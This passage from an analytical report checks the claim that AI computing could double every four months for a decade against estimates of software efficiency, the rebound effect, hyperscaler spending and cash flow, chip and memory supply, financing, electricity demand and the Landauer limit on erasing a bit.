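| Power | 2.0× | 6× | 58 million× |
| Speed per dollar | 1.3× | 1.3× (unchanged) | 16× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 6.1× | 69 million× |

Faster chips would supply a factor of 110, so the number of chips would have to grow by a factor of about 10 million. The estimate for faster chips is generous, because AI chips in general became only 1.38 times faster each year at 16-bit precision, the number format Pilz and colleagues used for their main trend. The leading machines did better because their owners bought the best chips available. At the slower rate, the number of chips would have to grow 5.8-fold a year.

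Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. They thought the chips and money were feasible but expected power to be the main constraint. If speed instead grew eightfold a year from Colossus onwards, the leading machine in June 2030 would need more than 900 million chips.

Training compute has grown faster than the machines because the largest runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Company-owned machines, measured at their fastest number format, sped up about 3.0-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives the 4.2-fold annual growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2018 and 2024. If runs kept lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the largest in 2030 would take about 16 months. Longer runs also add nothing to the world's total capacity, because they leave less time on the same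 chips for other work.

### Software efficiency in training

Software efficiency improves when better software reaches the same level of performance with less compute. If it improves threefold a year, a model that took 300 units of compute to train last year takes 100 today. Researchers often multiply physical compute by the accumulated software gain and call the product *effective compute*.

To estimate the gain in training efficiency, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two methods. The first is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the required compute falls. The second is to fit a statistical model relating compute, ability and date across all the models.

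Few models reach any given level, so the first method can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that fivefold gain would be a 244-million-fold improvement. Statistical models avoid such results, but they often assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the rate in one widely used estimate up to nine times slower.

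Estimates of the yearly gain vary with the method used, even within one project. According to Epoch AI, the main approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a sixfold gain, a simpler regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons of individual models gave about tenfold.

Published estimates of efficiency gains in training vary widely. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, cited in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year by attributing to software the growth in METR's time horizons that additional compute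 can't explain. However, its link between compute and time horizons comes from only two families of models.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets its figure by subjectively weighting the trends at different levels of ability.

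As MIRI's title suggests, the 60-fold figure is about catching up with abilities that other models already have, which is easier than advancing the state of the art. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute that trained BERT, so an estimate of the world's total need for computing has to count both.

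*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that better software cut the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability by up to 8,000-fold during the period it covers. The leading models, however, still depended mainly on more computing. The compute behind them grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

### Do software gains depend on growing compute?

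Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without certain innovations and measured how much extra compute each omission required. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. Their savings overlapped, so the combined gain was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

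Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers, the design today's language models use, with their predecessor, the LSTM, at different model sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a later change in the balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows. Everything else contributed about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year.

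If this is right, software progress depends partly on hardware growth. Software would improve much more slowly if companies stopped adding compute, so no one can safely assume that better software will make up for a shortage of chips. The evidence is thin, since the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations and the conclusion concerns models trained with 10^23. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's article describes as a major source of progress. The article notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

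### Software efficiency in inference

Inference efficiency matters more for running AI services day to day. Outsiders can't see how many operations a company uses to produce an answer, so researchers estimate this from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

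Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition, which reduces profit margins. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run and so should sell for little more than their running cost. The price of a given score from these models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware prices improved about 1.43-fold a year, and dividing by that leaves 3.2-fold a year for software, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

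This figure covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the same calculation gives 0.85, which would mean efficiency fell slightly, though the margin of error allows for some improvement. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the higher figure because customers who watch their costs will choose the best-value models. That is reasonable, but the cost of producing the average answer may have fallen by less than 3.2-fold a year.

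Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner margins. Some of the saving also comes from spending more on training, because developers can train a small model for longer than usual so that it costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

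*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three often-quoted sources put the halving time for compute at six to eight months, or a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is for training, another comes from the prices in Gundlach and Lynch's study, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

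Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the 3.2-fold figure for inference. Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, a similar one for image recognition, and the figure of 9% a year for improvements that don't depend on scale share the other half. The average is about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5.

### How results can grow eightfold on slower-growing hardware

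These rates are high enough to make the four-month claim plausible if it refers to effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold and investment grows 2.5-fold, so physical computing grows 3.75-fold. Software then has to contribute only a factor of 2.7 to reach the tenfold total.

To double every four months, the useful work people get from AI has to grow eightfold a year. The computing power of chips sold and installed has recently grown 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven to nine months. At that pace, software would have to improve 2.4- to 3.2-fold a year to make up the difference.

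If software improved threefold a year for ten years, it would account for a factor of 59,000 in the billionfold increase, and hardware would have to supply the remaining factor of 18,000. No one has shown that software can improve so quickly for another decade. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, hardware would have to grow 5.3-fold a year to reach the same total.

### The rebound effect

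When better software makes results cheaper, people use more of them, which offsets some of the saving in computing. Economists call this the rebound effect, and the Jevons paradox is its extreme form.

The size of a rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose software cuts the computing needed for each result by a factor of g, and the price falls by the same factor. With a constant elasticity e,

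growth in results = g^e

growth in computing = g^(e − 1)

If g is 3 and the elasticity is 0.5, people use 1.7 times as many results and computing falls by 42%. At an elasticity of 1, people use three times as many results and computing stays the same. At 1.5, computing rises by 73%.

Most measured elasticities are close to one or below it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Different companies often sell the same open model, so the researchers could compare their daily prices and sales. They found short-run elasticities just above one. Some of that response is customers switching between sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. They concluded that a short-run Jevons paradox was unlikely.

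OpenAI heavily discounted two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Most of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, so these figures greatly overstate how much the discounts raised total use.

Studies of ordinary cloud computing suggest the same. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and lower, more recent estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. None of these estimates directly measures demand for AI computing.

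With an elasticity of about one, falling prices alone can't explain the growth in AI use. If the price of a result fell by two-thirds each year, use would triple. Eightfold annual growth from price alone would require an elasticity of about 1.9. At an elasticity of one, the rest of that growth would have to come from new users, new uses and better models.

Better models seem to be especially important. Demirer and colleagues found that models as good as the best of 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, which suggests that they moved to better models. Similarly, Gundlach and Lynch's price study found that the cost of running the best available model on a set of tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of achieving a given score on them fell. The cost rose because the best models were larger and generated more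 text before answering.

Epoch AI's article on compute spending explains why efficiency might encourage investment. If better software makes a training run of any given size produce a better model, larger runs become more attractive too. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid software progress, so better software does not always reduce spending. This does not show that better software caused the increase, since investors may have spent more because AI was becoming useful for other reasons.

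*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because greater efficiency encouraged new uses. Anthropic's total computing bill also rose despite savings from better software. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

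*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that growth in computing use could continue without a natural stopping point. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and more computing always allows a longer chain of reasoning or a wider search. That may hold for difficult research or programming, but many users don't need the best possible answer. Demirer and colleagues found that most demand on OpenRouter and Azure was for models well below the best available, especially for tasks such as translation and role-play. Once a model does such a task well enough, further efficiency gains are more likely to reduce computing use.

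Across data centres as a whole, efficiency gains have offset much of the growth in use. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that their workload rose by 340% while their energy consumption rose by only 20% to 70%, which implies that energy use per unit of work fell by 61% to 73%. These figures don't show how much of the extra work people requested because computing had become cheaper.

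It is safer to forecast chip and electricity needs from the observed growth in hardware than from a demand forecast minus software gains. Companies bought 2.5 to 3.3 times as much computing power each year while their software was improving, so those rates already include both the savings and the rebound. Subtracting the savings again would count them twice. Over ten years, the same rates compound to about 10,000 to 150,000 times as much computing power.

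## Check the cost and the supply of chips

Each year a dollar buys more computing, so spending grows more slowly than compute does:

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ gain in compute per dollar

If compute grows eightfold in a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much, spending grows 5.3-fold. The time until spending reaches some limit, such as a country's whole output, is then

years = log(limit ÷ spending now) ÷ log(growth in spending)

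The date depends on the logarithms of the limit and the starting figure, so errors in either have little effect on it. At 5.3-fold annual growth, doubling the limit or halving the starting figure delays the date by only five months.

### An extrapolation from 2022

In CSET's *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made this calculation for the original 3.4-month trend. They priced computing at about $450 per petaflop/s-day, using the advertised price of Google's TPU v3 chips and assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. They chose a low price to avoid exaggerating the problem. At that price, training GPT-3 would cost $1.65 million, although they thought $4.6 million was probably closer.

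By the end of 2021, the trend line called for a model trained with just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser compared the costs after that with some of the most expensive projects in science:

| Cost of the largest training run | Comparison | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
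| $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | October 2024 |
| More than $20 trillion | The entire output of the United States | June 2026 |

These dates assume that computing never gets cheaper. The last date would move to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

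Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and kept each for three years. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed all of those chips for three years. If they had underestimated the supply tenfold, that date would have been only a year later. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute implied by the trend line.

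They were right about the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest training runs would have reached a million petaflop/s-days around the end of 2023, two years behind the trend line. By June 2026, they would have used about a thousandth of the compute projected by that line.

Cheaper chips did not make the four-month doubling sustainable. Compute per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, faster than in Lohn and Musser's most optimistic case. But they calculated that even that case would prolong the doubling by less than a year.

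The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, nevertheless more than tripled their spending on buildings and equipment, from $131 billion in 2021 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Lohn and Musser had thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as physicists spent on finding the Higgs boson. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly three-quarters of that sum on computing for all its models. Coordinating many chips also proved less of an obstacle than Lohn and Musser feared. They thought it was arguably the main barrier to larger models at a time when one of the biggest training runs used 4,480 GPUs, but by March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000.

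An extrapolation like theirs can show that a growth rate cannot last beyond a certain date, but it is not a reliable way to predict how much people will spend before then.

### The same calculation with 2026 figures

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle are building most of the AI data centers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. Other estimates for 2026 are slightly lower, partly because some companies count leased equipment and others don't.

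Not all of this money goes on AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But $800 billion is a good enough starting point for a calculation that can tolerate a 50% error.

The same companies' accounts provide a check on the gain in compute per dollar. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since that release. The computing power of chips sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.7 gives a gain in compute per dollar of almost 50% a year, close to the 49% measured from chip prices. The next table applies that 49% to two growth rates and adds the analysts' consensus that Vanguard reports.

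| Year | Spending if compute sold grows 8× a year | Spending if it grows 2.5× a year | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $4.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $23 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $124 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $665 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

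If computing doubled every four months, annual spending on it would match world output, roughly $120 trillion, in 2029 and be more than five times that amount in 2030. To keep spending growth at the present 70% a year, compute per dollar would have to improve 4.7-fold every year instead of 1.5-fold.

The cost of data centres gives a second way to estimate the same date. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $41 billion. He scales this up from a 200-megawatt site, where computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building and its cooling $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion.

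Published estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary widely, partly because some count only the power used by servers and others count the whole site's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, which includes cooling. The investment firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025, while Nvidia said $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was thinking of future, more expensive chips. Foxconn, which assembles servers, later put a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

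At $41 billion per gigawatt, $800 billion would pay for about 20 gigawatts. Even with more efficient chips, eightfold annual growth in computing would require six times as many new gigawatts each year as the year before, or about 120 in 2027, 700 in 2028 and more than 4,000 in 2029. The gigawatts added in 2029 would cost $170 trillion. Spending would exceed world output in 2029 by this method, and in 2029 or 2030 by the first.

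Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including the cost of capital. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, and that cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use. Electricity would then cost about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, so even free power would make AI computing only slightly cheaper. How long the servers last matters much more. If companies had to replace them after three years, the yearly cost would rise to about $13 billion, and if they lasted seven, it would fall to $7 billion.

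The slower growth path, in which computing grows 2.5-fold a year, would also become unaffordable, though later. Computing would cost about $140 trillion in 2036, more than the world's current annual output. The recent growth in chip sales therefore can't last for a decade either, unless compute per dollar starts to improve much faster.

### Spending has caught up with cash flow

Companies will run short of their own money long before their spending approaches the size of the world economy. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before investing any of it. Subtracting capital spending leaves free cash flow, which a company can use to pay dividends or repay debt. When free cash flow turns negative, the company has to fund further investment from savings, loans or new shares.

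In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. On those trends, fitted to quarterly accounts since the second quarter of 2023, their combined spending would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it. On the same trends, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Epoch AI warned that these were simple extrapolations, and that a different starting date for the data could move the combined date by a quarter either way.

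Free cash flow turned negative early at Alphabet and Meta. By Fitzgerald's count, it was negative at both companies and at Amazon in the third quarter of 2026. Together with Microsoft, the three had generated $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year before. Alphabet's quarterly figure of minus $9.1 billion included a European fine and stocks of chips that it planned to sell, so that quarter alone overstates how quickly its position worsened.

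All five companies remain profitable, and their profits are growing, according to Epoch AI. A company pays for a server upfront but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's working life, which Google puts at six years. Profits would fall later if the servers earned less than expected.

The companies have begun to borrow heavily and sell new shares. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that the five had raised $255 billion from investors so far that year, more than twice the total for 2025.

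Their promises of future spending are larger still. The Chinese news report *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026), citing a Bloomberg count, put the five companies' commitments at more than $3 trillion in late October. About $1.3 trillion was for leases that had not yet started, and the rest was for equipment, energy and other purchases. Alphabet's commitments had grown almost eightfold in a year, to over $1 trillion. Some of these contracts run for decades and some have nothing to do with data centres, so the total isn't a spending plan for the next few years.

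At the end of October the companies still planned to spend more. Fitzgerald puts their combined forecasts for 2026, excluding Oracle, at $720 billion to $740 billion, and expects about $1 trillion in 2027. Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

A few days later, on 5 November, US technology shares had their worst day in more than a year. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, attributes the fall to investors' fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, and to worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Nvidia's shares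 fell 9% during the day and CoreWeave's fell 12%. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

Stanciuc (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026) also linked the fall to the elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. The decline continued for weeks. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than 4% on 25 November (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). By 1 December the broader S&P 500 had lost all its gains for the year (Faridi, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*, 2026). Nvidia fell another 7% on 4 December, when investors again questioned whether AI companies could earn enough to pay for their commitments (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*).

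A company can keep building when its share price falls, but issuing new shares becomes a more expensive way to raise money, just as the largest companies have started to need outside funds. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave are more exposed because they depend on loans, and lenders can charge them more.

### Chips, packaging and memory

Factory capacity limits the supply of chips, however much buyers can spend. An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer, which a factory processes in hundreds of steps. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced chips. In a later stage called advanced packaging, manufacturers mount the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. A shortage of wafers, packaging or memory delays the finished product, even when the other two are plentiful.

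Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that in January 2026 TSMC announced it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion. The five large buyers among its customers expect to spend about fourteen times as much. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that when OpenAI's chief executive asks for 100 times more chips, TSMC tells him he is crazy. Heim explained that a chip factory is so expensive that it must run at around 80% of capacity to be viable, so TSMC won't build one for demand that might not appear.

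Factories also usually take two to three years to start production, and longer to reach full volume. At the four-month rate, the number of chips would have to grow about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in the three years it can take to open a new factory. TSMC would have to commit the money for all of that capacity now, before the demand existed.

AI companies have so far grown faster than the chip industry by taking production away from other products. The memory market suggests this is getting harder. Heim said in spring 2026 that there was not enough memory, that much of it would go to AI chips, and that smartphones would cost more as a result. Memory makers wanted to expand but lacked clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made), and the few companies that could build them were fully booked.

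Three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, the memory that is stacked to make high-bandwidth memory. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), thought this gave them unprecedented power over prices. According to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Bernstein expects the next generation of high-bandwidth memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, about three times the earlier price.

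These prices already affect the cost of computing. Memory makes up about $2 million of the $7.8 million that Morgan Stanley estimates for one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and Bernstein puts the whole rack at $9.1 million. Tom's Hardware calculates that, even at the same price per gigabyte, one type of memory in the rack costs three times as much as in the previous model because the rack contains three times as much of it. The new racks are also much faster, so computing can still get cheaper. But if memory stays scarce, compute per dollar may improve by less than 49% a year, and any given growth in computing would require more spending than the table above shows.

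Packaging lead times are another reason to expect steady growth instead of sudden jumps. Zafar describes packaging and memory as the two main constraints on AI chips. Extra wafers don't help a company until it has also reserved packaging and memory, so each new order depends on several suppliers that all fear overbuilding.

### Whether revenue can pay for it

People who expect growth to continue point to how quickly AI companies' revenue has risen. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for this programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. That is more than the roughly $40 billion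 a year the company was spending on computing in the third quarter, though it also has other costs.

Epoch AI explains how a young company can borrow so much. A separate company, created for the purpose, borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's payments to service the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which makes the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected part. Google similarly backs another $15.2 billion of loans for the buildings.

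Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips the same way by 2028, which would take about $700 billion of debt at the price of the first deal.

Amazon's leaders are similarly confident. According to Fitzgerald, they expect their cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years.

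The opposing view is that lenders will lose patience before the revenue arrives. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that new forms of finance move risk around without removing it, though he does not predict a collapse. A large company's own debt may look modest while separate companies borrow heavily to build the data centres it rents. Those loans depend on a few tenants, on chips that may soon be obsolete, and on continued demand for AI.

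In the Anthropic deal, for example, a fall in demand for AI might lead Anthropic to stop paying just as the chips lost value and Broadcom's sales declined. Investors would then need Broadcom's guarantee when it was worth least. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to financial stability moderate in its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026). It added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

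Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032. Investment would average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 onwards, a larger share than the country spent on its canal, railway, electricity or motorway booms. At Epoch AI's $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of computing equipment, running those sites would cost roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling. Customers would have to pay at least that much for AI to cover the cost. Amazon's trillion-dollar target suggests that the sum is not absurd, but Anthropic's $47 billion shows how far revenue still has to grow.

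Analysts' recent forecasts have been too low, which supports the optimists in the near term. The consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), and the current forecast of flat spending after 2027 may also prove too low. However, the companies funded their 2026 spending largely with cash they no longer have to spare, and the latest forecasts predate the market fall.

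Neither side is discussing growth close to a doubling every four months, which requires spending to grow more than fivefold a year. Epoch AI thinks the production of computing power is unlikely to accelerate even moderately without dramatic economic changes, because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

If spending stays flat after 2027, as the consensus implies, the computing power of chips sold will grow only as fast as compute per dollar. At 49% a year, computing power sold would double every 21 months, close to the old pace of Moore's law, and increase about 50-fold in ten years. If spending rose to $6 trillion a year, or 5% of current world output, the increase would be about 400-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

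## Convert computing into power and compare it with physical limits

Even if money and factories placed no limit on AI, and its computing doubled every four months for ten years, the chips would still need electricity, nearly all of which would become heat. Dividing computing speed by energy efficiency gives the rate at which the chips would use electricity and, therefore, approximately the rate at which they would release heat.

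Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so together they can perform about 2 × 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that running every chip at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and everything else on the site, which is close to the peak demand of New York State. Dividing the speed by the power gives about 6.7 × 10^11 operations per joule.

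Epoch AI arrived at 30 gigawatts by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their maximum rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. The multiplier is based on data centres built around Nvidia's GB200 chips, so it will be somewhat wrong for others.

### Thirty gigawatts, compounded

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. If computing grows eightfold in a year, power demand therefore grows about 5.7-fold (8 ÷ 1.4).

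The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI's power demand would have to grow about 117-fold to pass that level. The formula used earlier for spending gives the date when this would happen.

The table applies it to the four-month claim, with and without better chips, and to the recent growth in chip sales. Its last column compares the result after ten years with all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.74 × 10^17 watts. (Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, and Earth intercepts it over a disc of its own radius.)

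| Growth in computing per year | Growth in efficiency per year | AI passes 3.5 terawatts after | Power after ten years | Compared with sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | none | 27 months | 3.2 × 10^19 W | 185 times |
| 8× | 1.4× | 33 months | 1.1 × 10^18 W | 6 times |
| 2.5× | 1.4× | 8 years | 9.9 × 10^12 W | 0.006% |

If computing demand doubled every four months, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates at some point in 2028. Better chips would delay that by about five months. If chip sales kept growing at their recent pace, AI would reach that level in 2034 and need almost three times present world output by the end of 2035. That is far more power than anyone plans to build, but it is not physically absurd.

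Comparing 30 gigawatts of capacity with the 3.5 terawatts that power stations produced on average overstates AI's power use, because some chips wait months for installation and those in use rarely run at full power. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, projected in 2025 that generative AI's computing equipment would draw about 5 gigawatts by the end of that year, or 6.5 gigawatts with the institute's 30% allowance for cooling and other overheads. The institute inferred the 5-gigawatt figure, which excludes other kinds of AI, from Nvidia's shipments and assumptions about how heavily the chips are used.

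Estimates of how much electricity AI uses today differ nearly fivefold, but this has little effect on whether computing demand can keep doubling every four months for a decade. Starting from 6.5 gigawatts instead of 30 would delay the 2028 crossing by nine to ten months. After ten years of eightfold annual growth, AI would still need 1.4 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, even with improving chips.

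### The energy it takes to erase a bit

To keep AI at 30 gigawatts while its computing grew eightfold a year, engineers would have to make chips eight times more efficient every year, or about a billion times more efficient in ten years. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, not counting cooling, so each operation takes 7 × 10^-13 joules. A chip a billion times more efficient would have to use less than 7 × 10^-22 joules per operation.

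That is less than the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified this minimum in 1961. It can be derived by considering a box that contains one gas molecule and is divided in half by a thin wall. The molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started.

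One way is to take out the wall and slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half of the box. A gas of one molecule at temperature T in volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Halving its volume takes work equal to

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from half the box to the whole box, = kT ln 2

If the surroundings hold the temperature steady, the molecule ends with the same energy it had at the start. All the work must therefore leave the box as heat.

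No other method can erase a bit while releasing less heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be in either of two states, which gives it an entropy of k ln 2. Afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy is zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

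At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. The chip that would hold AI's power constant would have to use less than a quarter of that energy per operation. With eightfold yearly improvement, efficiency would reach the limit after 9.3 years if each operation erased one bit, or after eight years if it erased 16 bits, the length of one number.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit means that power use could not stay constant through a billionfold increase in computing, but it would not by itself prevent the increase. After ten years, AI would be performing 2.1 × 10^31 operations a second. If each operation erased 16 bits at the minimum energy, the total power would be about one terawatt, less than a third of the electricity the world generates now. Ordinary chips could not sustain this growth because they have to use far more than the minimum energy.

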